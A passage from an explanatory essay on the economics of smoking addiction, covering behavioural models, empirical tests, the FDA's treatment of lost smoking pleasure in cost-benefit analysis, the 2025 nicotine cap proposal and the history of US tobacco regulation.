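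The economist Steven Suranovic objects that people in this model feel regret only after the harm begins, while many real smokers regret starting long before they fall ill. The objection is somewhat weaker if being unable to stop counts as a harm, since many smokers discover within a few years that they can't stop.

### Trapped by the cost of quitting

In 1999, Suranovic, Robert Goldfarb and Thomas Leonard proposed a different explanation for regret. The smoker in their model takes into account that cigarettes shorten her life, but in each period she chooses how much to smoke without planning her future smoking. When she cuts down, she suffers withdrawal, which is worse the more she cuts and the more she has smoked in the past. Smoking in each period therefore makes it harder to quit later, which she does not consider when she chooses how much to smoke.

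*An Economic Model of Youth Smoking* (Suranovic, 2005) simulates such smokers from the age of 15. The lighter of two examples smokes about ten cigarettes a day. At first he is better off than if he did not smoke, but from about 20 he is worse off, and he does not quit until 34, when continuing becomes more painful than stopping. The heavier smoker is worse off from about 25 and quits at 39. For about fourteen years, each would have reason to regret smoking but chooses every year to continue. Both start smoking and become trapped even though they overestimate the danger, believing that each cigarette takes 39 minutes off their lives when the actual figure is 7 to 11 minutes.

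Whether these simulated lives went badly depends on how much weight we give each year. If a life without smoking scores 100 and every year counts equally, the lighter smoker scores 96.4 and the heavier one 93.4. With a discount rate of 25%, they score 101 and 113, because nearly all the weight falls on the pleasant early years. Suranovic prefers to count every year equally and concludes that smoking harmed them both. He argues that raising the immediate cost of smoking would do more for teenagers than further warnings about their future health, which they already take seriously. A small tax would lead them to smoke less and quit earlier, but only a high one would stop many of those who already smoke.

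### Plans that fail when the moment comes

Thomas Schelling, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, describes a man who destroys his cigarettes, swears never to smoke again and three hours later is out looking for a store that is still open. None of the smokers described so far would do this. A planner who expected to want a cigarette in three hours would keep the pack, and someone who never looks past the current period would not bother to destroy it.

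To explain such behaviour, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. In their paper, Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), assume that a person deciding today maximises

U₀ + β × (δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

where U₀ is her utility today, U₁ her utility in the next period, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and β, a number below 1, shrinks everything that is not happening now.

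Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a pleasure of 5 now and does her a harm of 8 in the next period. Let δ be 1 and β be a half, as for the person who planned on Monday to go to the gym and stayed at home on Friday. She smokes today because she halves only the later harm, and 5 − 4 = 1. She plans not to smoke tomorrow because she halves both the pleasure and the harm, and half of 5 − 8 is −1.5. She could smoke every day for years while intending each day to stop the next.

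A tax that costs her 2 per cigarette, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal payments, would change today's sum to 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, so she would not smoke. By the weights she uses for every day except the current one, she would gain 3 each day, because she would give up a pleasure of 5 and avoid a harm of 8. She would support the tax even by today's weights, because she would lose 1 by missing today's cigarette but gain 1.5 from not smoking tomorrow.

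The same tax would hurt a smoker who has no present bias and gets a pleasure of 9 from each cigarette. She smokes because 9 exceeds 8, so when the tax stops her, she loses 1 for each cigarette she gives up. Present bias therefore gives a reason to tax cigarettes only if enough smokers have it.

People with present bias may not know that they have it. Someone who doesn't know will think that one more cigarette does little harm because she is about to quit, and she would be right if she kept to her plan. Gruber and Köszegi cite the surveys of high school seniors. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had said they would not be smoking five years later were smoking, compared with 72% of those who had said they would. But Orphanides and Zervos could explain this just as well, since people who don't know that they are prone to addiction will also expect to quit.

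People who do know about their bias may try to restrict their own later choices. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) shows that someone with present bias who has not yet used a drug heavily can hold back by treating any lapse as the end of abstinence. The rule works because one cigarette then has the same consequences as a full relapse. No such rule is enough for someone with a long history of heavy use, who remains trapped in addiction.

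Gruber and Köszegi also estimated how large the tax should be. A typical smoker dies 6.1 years early, a loss they valued at $30.45 per pack, about 100 times the usual estimates of what a pack costs other people. Harm that people do to their later selves and ignore when they choose is called an internality. Gruber and Köszegi assumed a mild bias, with β at 0.9 over a month, so that smokers ignore about a tenth of the harm. That suggests a tax of about $3, but the tax can be lower because smokers who know about their bias already cut down a little to make things easier for their later selves. Most of the estimates fell between $1 and $3, when the average American cigarette tax was 65 cents. They included only early death, so the full internality would be larger.

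### Cues that trigger mistakes

Present-biased smokers still do what they most want at the moment of choice. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) doubt that addicts always do. They assume that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger this mistaken use, and that addicts understand the problem and try to manage it. In their model, a person chooses sensibly in a "cold" mode, but in a "hot" mode a cue such as the smell of smoke can lead her to use the drug regardless of what she prefers.

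Suppose an evening in a bar is worth 10 to a former smoker if she doesn't smoke, and each cigarette she smokes there leaves her 12 worse off. If the bar triggers a cigarette on half her visits, an average evening is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she goes. If it triggers one on nine visits in ten, an average evening is worth 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so she stays at home. Her decisions about the bar are rational, but every cigarette she smokes there is a mistake. We could learn nothing from cigarette sales about what she gains from smoking, and a smoking ban in the bar would give her the whole 10.

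Taxes work less well in the cue model than against present bias. Someone who would pay any price during a craving pays the tax and smokes anyway. A tax can still help her in calmer moments, for example by discouraging her from starting or from keeping cigarettes at home. Levy and colleagues, who compared these models to advise regulators, note that taxes improve welfare in the cue model only under further assumptions about when people smoke.

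The cue model rests on brain research that scientists interpret differently. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) describes the view, held by some scientists, that an addict's drug use becomes a habit in the strict sense, an action that a cue triggers regardless of its consequences. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* (2020) instead gives most importance to how much people value a drug compared with the other rewards available to them. If that is right, many addicts are making real choices between poor alternatives, and giving them something better to do may help more than removing cues. Both views can apply to the same person, and Bernheim and Rangel accept in *From Neuroscience to Public Policy* that people use addictive drugs sometimes rationally and sometimes by mistake.

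### Telling mistakes from preferences

If smoking is only sometimes a mistake, someone has to decide when. The smoker described earlier would pay $20 for a pack during a craving and $5 on a calm morning. Becker and Murphy could accept both prices as measures of the pack's value, because a cigarette is worth more to someone in withdrawal, just as water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. Gruber and Köszegi would reject the $20 if it reflected impatience, and Bernheim and Rangel would reject it if a cue had produced it.

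Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by a person's long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight she puts on the present. They point out that she would use these preferences herself if she voted today on a tax that started tomorrow. But a smoker who plans, while calm, to get through the evening without a cigarette may have forgotten how bad that feels. Present bias would then explain only part of the gap between her plan and what she does, and the rest would be a reasonable response to real discomfort.

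The case for discarding the craving figure is stronger when the evidence comes from more than one moment. Someone who avoids certain streets, hands her cigarettes to a friend or agrees to pay a penalty if she smokes is giving something up to act on her judgement. The case is also stronger if she holds the same view after withdrawal is over, because she then knows from experience what quitting involves. An urge that comes and goes with an advertisement, which doesn't change the cigarette or its effects, is more likely to be a mistake than one that comes on a stressful day, when smoking may bring real relief. None of these signs is conclusive. People can also bind themselves foolishly, for example by promising never to eat dessert again.

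### What the tests can and cannot separate

The models lead to different predictions that researchers can check with data on prices, contracts and happiness.

| What goes wrong | Smokes less once a future tax is announced? | Pays to restrict later smoking? | Can gain from a tax on her own smoking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rational plan) | Yes | No | No |
| Misjudges her own proneness | Yes | No | Only if she underestimates the risk |
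| Ignores the future cost of quitting | No | No | Yes |
| Present bias | Yes | Yes, if she knows about it | Yes |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Yes, in calm moments | Yes | Sometimes |

Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, tested the rational model in 1994 using cigarette sales in American states between 1955 and 1985. Sales were lower when the next year's price was higher, as the model predicts, and many later studies found the same. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, had already found that younger and less educated people behaved more short-sightedly than others.

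This test has a serious weakness, however, because smokers can respond to next year's price only if they can predict it. Gruber and Köszegi found that states passed only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When they allowed for each state's own trend in smoking, the result reversed, and higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test to ordinary foods and found that milk, eggs and oranges looked addictive too. Consumption of most things changes slowly, so this year's figure is closely related to next year's whether or not anyone is planning ahead, and the test therefore cannot show that cigarettes are rationally addictive.

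Gruber and Köszegi therefore studied what people did after a state had passed a tax increase but before it took effect, using 68 tax changes where this gap lasted at least a month. Cigarette sales rose in the gap because people stocked up. California, for example, announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. To measure smoking rather than purchases, Gruber and Köszegi used birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which recorded how much each new mother smoked. Their estimate implies that announcing a 25-cent increase reduced smoking among these women by about 4.5% before the increase took effect.

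These women were looking ahead, which counts against models in which smokers consider only the current period, including the strict version of the quitting-cost model. But pregnant women have unusually good reasons to plan, and a 16-year-old boy might not respond the same way. The result also does not distinguish a consistent planner from one with present bias, because both cut down when they expect to smoke less later. In principle, the size of the response to taxes one, two or three months away would reveal the bias, but Gruber and Köszegi could not measure it precisely enough.

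Commitment devices, by which people restrict their own later choices, offer a sharper test. A consistent planner might buy nicotine gum, because it makes quitting less unpleasant, but she has no reason to choose a penalty that only makes smoking worse. Yet smokers do set themselves such penalties. In one experiment, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, reports the most informative trial, which they ran with a bank in the Philippines on about 2,000 smokers. The bank offered a randomly chosen group of them a savings account that paid no interest. Those who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

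Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. After six months, those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, when nobody still had money at stake. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. Economists later tried the same kind of offer with limits on phone apps.

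The trial is strong evidence that the smokers who signed up were not following a consistent plan, since a consistent planner could have quit without risking her deposit. It doesn't show whether present bias or cues were the problem, because either would make a penalty attractive. The 89% who declined are harder to interpret, because some may have been content to smoke, while others may have wrongly expected to quit without help, distrusted the bank or feared that they would fail and lose their money. Gruber and Köszegi point out that markets are unlikely to supply many commitment devices. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling a drug that cancelled it.

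Failed attempts to quit are harder to interpret than deposits. Becker and Murphy see them as a sensible search for a method that works. Gruber and Köszegi reply that American smokers in the early 1990s tried to quit about once every eight and a half months on average, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. They find it implausible that people need so many tries to learn how hard quitting is.

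The remaining test is whether taxes make smokers better off. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to large surveys in the United States and Canada that asked people how happy they were. The American survey's options were very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Because a tax changes who smokes, Gruber and Mullainathan used characteristics such as age and education to predict who was likely to smoke. When taxes rose, the happiness of likely smokers increased relative to that of other people. If every smoker were an informed, consistent planner, a tax should have made them less happy.

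This survey result is the most direct evidence that a tax can help the people who pay it. A defender of the rational model could reply that likely smokers often live with other smokers, so a woman may be happier because the tax persuaded her husband to quit. Present bias, cues and quitting costs could also each produce the result, and we cannot tell from the surveys which of them did.

Levy and colleagues conclude that no test clearly separates rational from less-than-rational models of smoking. That is true of the price studies, but the Philippine trial is stronger evidence than this suggests, because its deposits are very hard to explain if every smoker follows a consistent plan. A systematic review, *Economic theory and evidence on smoking behavior of adults* (2008), found some support for rational, imperfectly rational and irrational models. One reason may be that smokers differ, so that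 each model describes some of them. If so, a regulator who wants to know whether a tax would help needs to know how many smokers resemble those who signed the contract, and choosing a model won't tell her that.

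## Should lost smoking pleasure count as a cost of regulation?

American regulators have had to estimate what smokers get out of smoking without knowing how many of them resemble the Filipino smokers who put down deposits. Since 1993, a presidential order has required federal agencies to set out the costs and benefits of any rule that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. When a rule leads people to smoke less, the agency counts their better health as a benefit, but it also has to decide how much of that benefit to subtract for any pleasure they lost. The share it subtracts is the lost-pleasure offset. If the health gain is worth $100 million and the offset is 30%, the agency counts $70 million.

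The offset for lost pleasure reflects how far an agency accepts the argument from popularity. Setting it at zero gives smokers' purchases no weight as evidence that smoking benefits them, while setting it at 100% treats the pleasure as worth as much to smokers as the health they lost.

### What the FDA subtracted

When the FDA proposed restricting minors' access to cigarettes in 1995, it did not count lost smoking pleasure as a cost, because adults could still buy cigarettes freely and it gave no weight to the enjoyment of smokers under 18. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency power over cigarettes. Congress granted that power in 2009, in a law that also required graphic warnings on packs.

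When the FDA proposed those warnings in November 2010, it halved its estimate of smokers' health gains. It credited this 50% offset to the health economist David Cutler and called it the "Cutler adjustment factor". According to Levy and colleagues, both sides disliked the offset. A group of health charities called the idea "wholly improper and inappropriate", while Robert Maness, an economist working for the tobacco industry, called the method "arbitrary and without any empirical support". Levy and colleagues also note that in a 2002 cost-benefit study, Cutler and others recognised the loss of pleasure but took no position on how to value it.

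In its final rule of June 2011, the FDA replaced the single figure with a range. It discussed present bias and cue-triggered mistakes, and its offset ran from 10% to 93%, depending on how far it trusted smokers' choices. A health gain of $100 million could therefore count as anything from $7 million to $90 million.

The agency also tried a method that needs no offset, based on what smokers would pay for help with quitting. If a smoker would pay at most $300 for a treatment that was sure to work, her choice implies that quitting is worth $300 to her after subtracting the lost pleasure and the withdrawal. The net benefits estimated this way were lower than the FDA's highest estimate of the rule's costs. But a smoker with present bias will offer too little, and one who wrongly expects to quit unaided next month may offer nothing. The method avoids choosing an offset only by assuming that smokers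 make sound choices about quitting.

Tobacco companies sued, and in August 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the warnings because the FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking. The judges therefore never had to consider lost pleasure, since smokers lose none if a warning doesn't change how much they smoke. The FDA issued a new rule in 2020 with 11 warnings. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, another appeals court has since upheld a delay of that rule because the agency had probably exceeded its narrow power to adjust existing warnings when it created two new ones.

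In 2014 the FDA proposed extending its authority to e-cigarettes and cigars, with an offset of 67% to 84%. In the final 2016 rule, it gave no offset and no estimate of the benefits. It calculated only how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs (a break-even analysis). By contrast, the Department of Housing and Urban Development considered offsets of 5% to 33% when it banned smoking in public housing.

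### How long does the loss last?

In a 2015 commentary, the economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued that the FDA should not count lost pleasure as a cost of tobacco rules, because most smokers start young and most regret having started. Chaloupka had earlier told the agency that the offset for lost pleasure should be no more than 10%, but he did not explain the figure.

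Their reasons are good grounds for distrusting the decision to start, but they apply less to a 50-year-old who already smokes and would miss it. Lawrence Jin, Donald Kenkel and two co-authors accept that people often start by mistake, but treat past smoking as something that now shapes what a smoker enjoys. They estimated that lost consumer surplus offset about 94% of the health gains from past American anti-smoking policies. For a hypothetical future policy that halved the rate of starting, raised quitting by a third and cut average smoking by a third, they estimated an offset of about 33%.

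Much of the disagreement is about how long the loss lasts. The smoker described earlier had a mood of −6 without a cigarette and −1 with one, while someone who had never smoked was at 0. On the day she quits, she loses the 5 points that each cigarette gave her. But her mood recovers as the effect of past smoking fades, and eventually she is better off than when she smoked. If we use her purchases to value the loss, our estimate is about right for the first few weeks, but we keep subtracting 5 points for the rest of her life.

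Cutler, Kenkel and two others counted only the short-term cost of withdrawal and concluded that the offset for most rules would be close to 5%. That is too low for anyone who would still miss the taste, the break from work or smoking with friends after withdrawal ended. It is probably about right for someone who smoked mainly to feel normal.

Cutler and his colleagues see no loss for people who never start smoking, because they never develop the taste and can be just as satisfied with other things. This is a better basis for the FDA's 1995 decision than the smokers' age. But the argument depends on the kind of taste. People who never hear opera don't miss it, yet some of them would have had a richer life with it. The case for counting such a loss is weaker for cigarettes, because much of their value to a regular smoker is relief from withdrawal.

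Economists who count lost pleasure as a cost begin with what smokers know about the risks. Three government economists, Elizabeth Ashley, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty, argued that lost pleasure could offset nearly all of the health gain from regulation, as did the industry's paid experts. If smokers know the risks, as Viscusi told the FDA on the tobacco companies' behalf, they have already weighed their health against their enjoyment, like the planners in Becker and Murphy's model.

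### Measuring the loss when smokers make mistakes

Levy and colleagues reject both positions. In their view, the fact that smokers make mistakes doesn't justify ignoring what they enjoy, and an agency should instead work out what they would choose without the mistakes. They borrow a method from environmental economics, where researchers use it to study buyers who, for example, pay too little attention to the running costs of a car. A person decides by her decision utility *d*, but how well things turn out for her depends on her experienced utility *v*. The two differ by a bias *b*:

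d = v − b

Suppose quitting would be worth $500 to a smoker, all things considered, but a bias makes it look worth only $200. She turns down a $250 treatment that would leave her $250 better off. The same bias makes cigarettes look worth more to her than they are. If a pack is worth $7 to her and the bias adds $4, she will pay up to $11 for it. At a price of $8, she buys it and ends up $1 worse off.

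The bias may come from ignorance, present bias or a false belief that quitting will be easy. Its source matters when a government chooses a policy, because information helps only people whose mistake it can correct. But whatever the source, how much smokers lose depends on the distance between two demand curves. The observed curve shows how many packs people buy at each price, and the unbiased curve shows how many they would buy if they were fully informed and followed their own considered judgement. Levy and colleagues use the observed curve to predict what people will do and the unbiased curve to judge whether they are better off.

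Suppose a woman buys 300 packs a year at $8 each. Each pack does $4 of harm to her health, and she buys ten fewer packs a year for every dollar the price rises. A tax of $4 per pack therefore cuts her smoking by 40 packs a year, which improves her health by 40 × $4 = $160.

To find out whether she is better off, we need to know what those 40 packs were worth to her. She would have paid just over $8 for the one she valued least and almost $12 for the one she valued most, so on average she would have paid $10, or $2 more than the price. If she has no bias, that $10 already allows for the harm, and losing the packs costs her 40 × $2 = $80. If she ignored the harm completely, each pack was really worth only $6 to her on average, or $2 less than she paid, so giving them up makes her $80 better off. In general, for a tax *t*, a bias *b* and *m* packs given up per dollar of tax, the change in her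 welfare is

½ × m × t × (2b − t)

With *m* at 10 and *t* at $4, the results are:

| Harm per pack that she ignores | Health gain | Enjoyment lost, beyond the price | Net change | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $160 | $80 | +$80 | 50% |
| $2 | $160 | $160 | $0 | 100% |
| $0 | $160 | $240 | −$80 | 150% |

The calculation leaves out the $1,040 in tax she pays on the 260 packs she still buys, because that money goes to the government, which can spend it or return it. It also leaves out the effects of secondhand smoke.

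The health gain is the same in every row, so an agency that calculates only that gain cannot tell whether it has helped the smoker. The rule leaves smokers worse off when the offset exceeds 100%, as it always does for informed smokers without any bias, however small the tax.

The offset also depends on how strong the policy is. If the woman ignores all $4 of harm per pack, a $1 tax leads her to give up ten packs that she barely wanted, and the offset is 12.5%. At $4 it is 50%. At $8 it reaches 100%, because 40 of the packs she gives up were worth more to her than their pre-tax price plus the harm, and losing them cancels the gain from giving up the other 40. A regulator who uses the same percentage for different rules, as the FDA's 2010 proposal did with a figure from the literature, is therefore likely to be wrong about at least one of them.

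Levy and colleagues' formula for the offset, *t* divided by 2*b*, fits only smokers who ignore all of the harm. Most smokers probably take some of it into account. On Gruber and Köszegi's figures, they overlook only about $3 of roughly $30 of harm per pack. With those figures in the example, a $3 tax cuts smoking by 30 packs, the health gain is $900 and the woman's net gain is only $45. The offset is 95%, yet the tax has helped her. So a very high offset, like the 93% at the top of the FDA's 2011 range, is consistent with a rule that makes smokers better off, though by much less than the health figures suggest.

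### Can anyone find the unbiased curve?

Sales data do not show what smokers would buy if they made no mistakes. Levy and colleagues call estimating it "a tall order" but suggest several methods. Researchers can measure how far smoking falls when an intervention corrects a mistake, or test whether people report being happier after a tax, as Gruber and Mullainathan did. They can also assume a particular bias and calculate what follows, as Gruber and Köszegi did, or find smokers who seem unbiased and use their demand as the benchmark.

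Cutler and his colleagues took the last approach. As stand-ins for rational smokers, they used people who wait more than half an hour after waking before their first cigarette, and college graduates aged 30 to 45. They admitted that some of the graduates had probably started by accident in their teens and would now prefer to quit. According to the FDA's review of this literature, Levy and colleagues noted that graduates may also smoke less because they are more patient. A less patient person who smokes more is not necessarily making a mistake, so researchers who count that difference as bias overstate the bias and understate the lost pleasure.

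The estimated loss also depends on assumptions about demand. If demand follows a curve that bends inwards, as many empirical studies assume, the estimated loss from halving consumption is about a third smaller than if demand is a straight line. Sophie Massin and Maxence Miéra argue that smokers who aren't addicted respond more strongly to prices. Packs that people would give up after a small price rise can't be worth much more to them than the price, so researchers who assume that addicted and unaddicted smokers respond alike will probably overestimate the loss.

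Libertarian critics would not adjust observed demand at all, because they regard a bias as an analyst's opinion about a purchase rather than an observed fact. Their concern applies to the worked example, where an official who wants the tax to pass can assume a bias of $4, and one who wants it to fail can assume none, without either observing anything new.

This is a good reason to demand evidence for any particular bias, but it doesn't justify assuming that there is none, since zero is also an estimate. The Philippine trial is evidence against zero bias for at least some smokers. The objection is strongest against precise figures, because we can be fairly confident that many smokers buy more cigarettes than they would on reflection, but we don't know how many more.

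### The 2025 proposal to cap nicotine

In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting the nicotine in cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco, most cigars and pipe tobacco to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco. The 100 leading cigarette brands averaged 17.2 milligrams per gram in 2017, so the cap would remove about 96% of their nicotine. The rule would not cover e-cigarettes, smokeless tobacco, heated tobacco or premium cigars. The agency aims to let people keep smoking if they want to, but with cigarettes too weak to keep them addicted.

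Smokers might respond to the nicotine cap by smoking more, as many did with light cigarettes. But unlike light cigarettes, the capped ones would have less nicotine in the tobacco itself. The FDA expects any extra smoking to stop quickly, because no way of smoking these cigarettes would yield enough nicotine to satisfy a craving.

The FDA estimated the health effects with a computer model that divides Americans by age, sex and whether they are current, former or never users of cigarettes and of smokeless products or e-cigarettes. In each simulated year, people start, quit, switch products or die at rates that depend on their group. The FDA ran the model with and without the cap and compared the number of deaths.

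No country had tried such a cap, so in 2018 the agency asked a panel of experts how people would react, telling them to assume a limit of 0.4 milligrams and no illegal sales. In the central estimate, first-year sales of the affected products are 60% lower than they would otherwise have been. The reduction is 4% in the low scenario and 99% in the high one. The central estimate is that 4.3 million people give up tobacco completely in that year, but the number could be anything from 45,000 to 15.6 million. These wide ranges mostly show how little anyone knows about the first year. The agency was also conducting a new survey of experts, based on the proposed limit of 0.7 milligrams.

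The FDA's central estimate is that, with the cap, smoking would fall over 40 years from about 10% of adults to less than 1%, while use of smokeless products and e-cigarettes would rise from about 7% to 11%. The cap would prevent about 2 million early deaths, including some 170,000 from second-hand smoke. The agency valued the benefits it could measure at $30.6 trillion, within a range of $7.6 trillion to $33.2 trillion, and the costs at $58 billion, mostly lost profits for tobacco companies.

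These estimates also assume that two other proposed rules, against menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars, would take effect in 2025, but neither did. When the FDA left them out, the cap's estimated long-run benefits were larger because there were more smokers for it to affect. By 2064, the estimated yearly value of preventing deaths from cigarettes and smokeless products was about a quarter higher.

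The benefits are so large partly because the FDA values each death prevented at $13.5 million. This is the value of a statistical life, which researchers infer from what people will pay for slightly lower risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,350 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.5 million to prevent one death. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs. The FDA thus relies on people's choices to value their lives but not their cigarettes. That is consistent only if people make better decisions about risky jobs than about smoking. This is plausible, because people often start smoking as teenagers and then struggle to quit, while few workers are trapped in a job they took at that age.

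The same valuations imply how much an unbiased smoker would have to enjoy smoking. The FDA scores quality of life from 0 to 1 and finds a gap of 0.051 between smokers and other people at age 55. It values a year in full health at about $608,500, so the gap is worth about $31,000 a year. A woman who smokes a pack a day at $8 a pack also spends nearly $3,000 a year on cigarettes. If she shared these valuations and made no mistakes, each pack would have to give her enjoyment worth more than $90, not counting the risk of dying early. Smokers may value their health less than the average American does, and some of the gap probably reflects poverty or illness that smoking didn't cause. Even so, a figure this high makes it hard to believe that most smokers are unbiased.

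### Counting withdrawal but not lost enjoyment

The FDA put a dollar value on some of what smokers would lose. It assumed that about a third of those who quit would have four or more withdrawal symptoms, another third would have fewer, and the rest would report none. It had no direct measure of how bad withdrawal feels, so it used the loss in quality of life from a chronic anxiety disorder, about 5% of full health. Symptoms lasted up to 30 days, most often about three days. A typical quitter with four or more symptoms would lose the equivalent of about 13 hours of healthy life, which the agency valued at a little over $900. The total for everyone who quits in the first year was $1.4 billion, or about $325 each.

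This figure is probably too low. The agency counted withdrawal only for people who quit in the first year, and it left out the occasional cravings that can last for years. It also left out people who switch to e-cigarettes after trying to quit and people who keep smoking the weaker cigarettes. But even ten times the figure would be tiny compared with the estimated benefits.

The FDA also counted the time smokers would spend looking for a substitute. It assumed one hour for each adult who uses the affected products, valued at about $35, which came to another $1.4 billion.

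It gave no figure for lost enjoyment and took no position on whether the net effect on smokers' own satisfaction would be positive or negative. Its reasons included the two that Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner had given, along with addiction and smokers' poor understanding of the dangers. It added that people often take up smoking to gain something else, such as their friends' acceptance. Years later they may no longer need that acceptance but still smoke to avoid withdrawal, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they now like.

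Experiments with weaker cigarettes show how hard it is to separate the enjoyment of smoking from the effects of nicotine. When researchers varied only the nicotine in a research cigarette, people liked it less as the nicotine fell. In other studies, people rated a cigarette more highly if told it contained nicotine, whether or not it did. The lower ratings for low-nicotine cigarettes may mean that smokers would lose a pleasure, or only that the cigarettes no longer relieved a craving. An economist who treated the ratings as a measure of consumer surplus would have to choose between these explanations, and couldn't do so from the ratings alone.

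These are good reasons to doubt any single figure, but they don't explain why the agency gave no range, though it had given one in 2011 and 2014. The agency says no reasonable estimate of the loss would change its conclusion that the benefits justify the costs. It points out that preventing deaths among people exposed to second-hand smoke is worth far more than all the costs, and those people lose no pleasure from smoking.

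By the FDA's figures, benefits to people other than smokers come to about $1.8 trillion, which leaves about $28.8 trillion for smokers. Even if lost pleasure offset 100% of the smokers' benefits, the remaining $1.8 trillion would be about 30 times the costs. The costs would exceed the benefits only if the offset were more than about 106%, which would mean that the cap made smokers as a group worse off.

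The studies that the FDA reviewed estimated the offset for people who quit at 5% to 99%, and the agency's conclusion holds across that range. But Levy and colleagues' framework implies an offset above 106% for informed smokers with no bias. Biased smokers can also have an offset that high if a rule is severe enough, like the tax above $8 in the example, and a cap that cuts sales by 60% in a year is severe.

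But a cap also differs from a tax in ways that should reduce the loss. A tax makes cigarettes more expensive without reducing smokers' desire for them. Under a cap, cigarettes would contain too little nicotine to sustain addiction, so the desire to smoke should fade, and those who still want nicotine could get it from other products. An estimate based on today's demand for cigarettes would therefore overstate what most smokers would lose in the long run.

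The people most likely to lose are the roughly one million Americans who smoke without regret and don't plan to quit soon. The FDA projects that less than 1% of adults would still smoke, which leaves room for about that many smokers, but the contented ones would have to smoke the weaker cigarettes too. Some would be happy with e-cigarettes or premium cigars. Others would lose a product they had good reason to buy so that a much larger number of unwilling smokers could quit.

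No cap was in force in late 2026. The FDA would first have to issue a final rule, and under the timetable in its 2025 analysis, the cap would not take effect until 2027.

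## How was tobacco regulated, and which measures reduced smoking?

Smoking fell sharply in the United States without any cap on nicotine. The share of adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). A cigarette sold today is much like one sold in 1965, so most of the fall came from changes in price, advertising, where people could smoke and what they thought of cigarettes. The popularity of cigarettes had depended on those things as well as on what smokers got from smoking.

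### Why strong rules took so long

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | British and American researchers publish the first large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General's report confirms the link |
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning on every pack, starting in 1966 |
| 1971 | Cigarette advertisements leave American television and radio |
| 1975 | Minnesota restricts smoking in most indoor public places |
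| 1988–1990 | Congress bans smoking on short domestic flights, then on nearly all of them |
| 1998 | The largest cigarette makers sign the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states |
| 2004 | Ireland bans smoking in workplaces, including pubs |
| 2005 | The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control takes effect |
| 2009 | The Tobacco Control Act gives the FDA power over cigarettes |
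| 2012 | Australia requires plain packaging |
| 2019 | Congress raises the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 |

The industry's campaign to cast doubt on the science caused part of the delay, but cigarettes also had political protection. Many legislators smoked, and farmers grew tobacco in southern states whose congressmen chaired powerful committees. Governments also earned a great deal from tobacco taxes. The harm was also slow to appear, because lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking.

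The first American law on cigarette warnings helped the companies in some ways. The Federal Trade Commission had planned to require a blunt warning on packs and in advertisements. Congress instead required a label saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and for several years barred the Commission and the states from requiring more. The companies' lawyers later cited the label as proof that customers had known the risk.

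This defence worked well. Smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages in any of them. Jurors tended to think that a smoker had made his own choice, which is the popularity argument applied to one person.

Two developments weakened the argument that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of Japanese smokers had higher rates of lung cancer, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes the disease. People who breathe others' smoke have not chosen to smoke. Then, in 1994, Mississippi sued the cigarette companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The plaintiffs in these suits were not the smokers themselves. *A Complex Achievement*, a history of the litigation, describes the suits as moving the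 legal argument from smokers' personal responsibility to the industry's corporate responsibility.

Most strong tobacco rules are recent. *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim, 2022) reports that regulation intensified over the previous two decades. The Framework Convention commits more than 180 parties to taxes, smoke-free places, limits on advertising and warnings that cover at least 30% of the pack. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it. The US Tobacco Control Act banned most flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol, and forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether or reduce their nicotine to zero.

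### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories settled with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The other four states, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, had already settled separately. More than 45 companies eventually joined the agreement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

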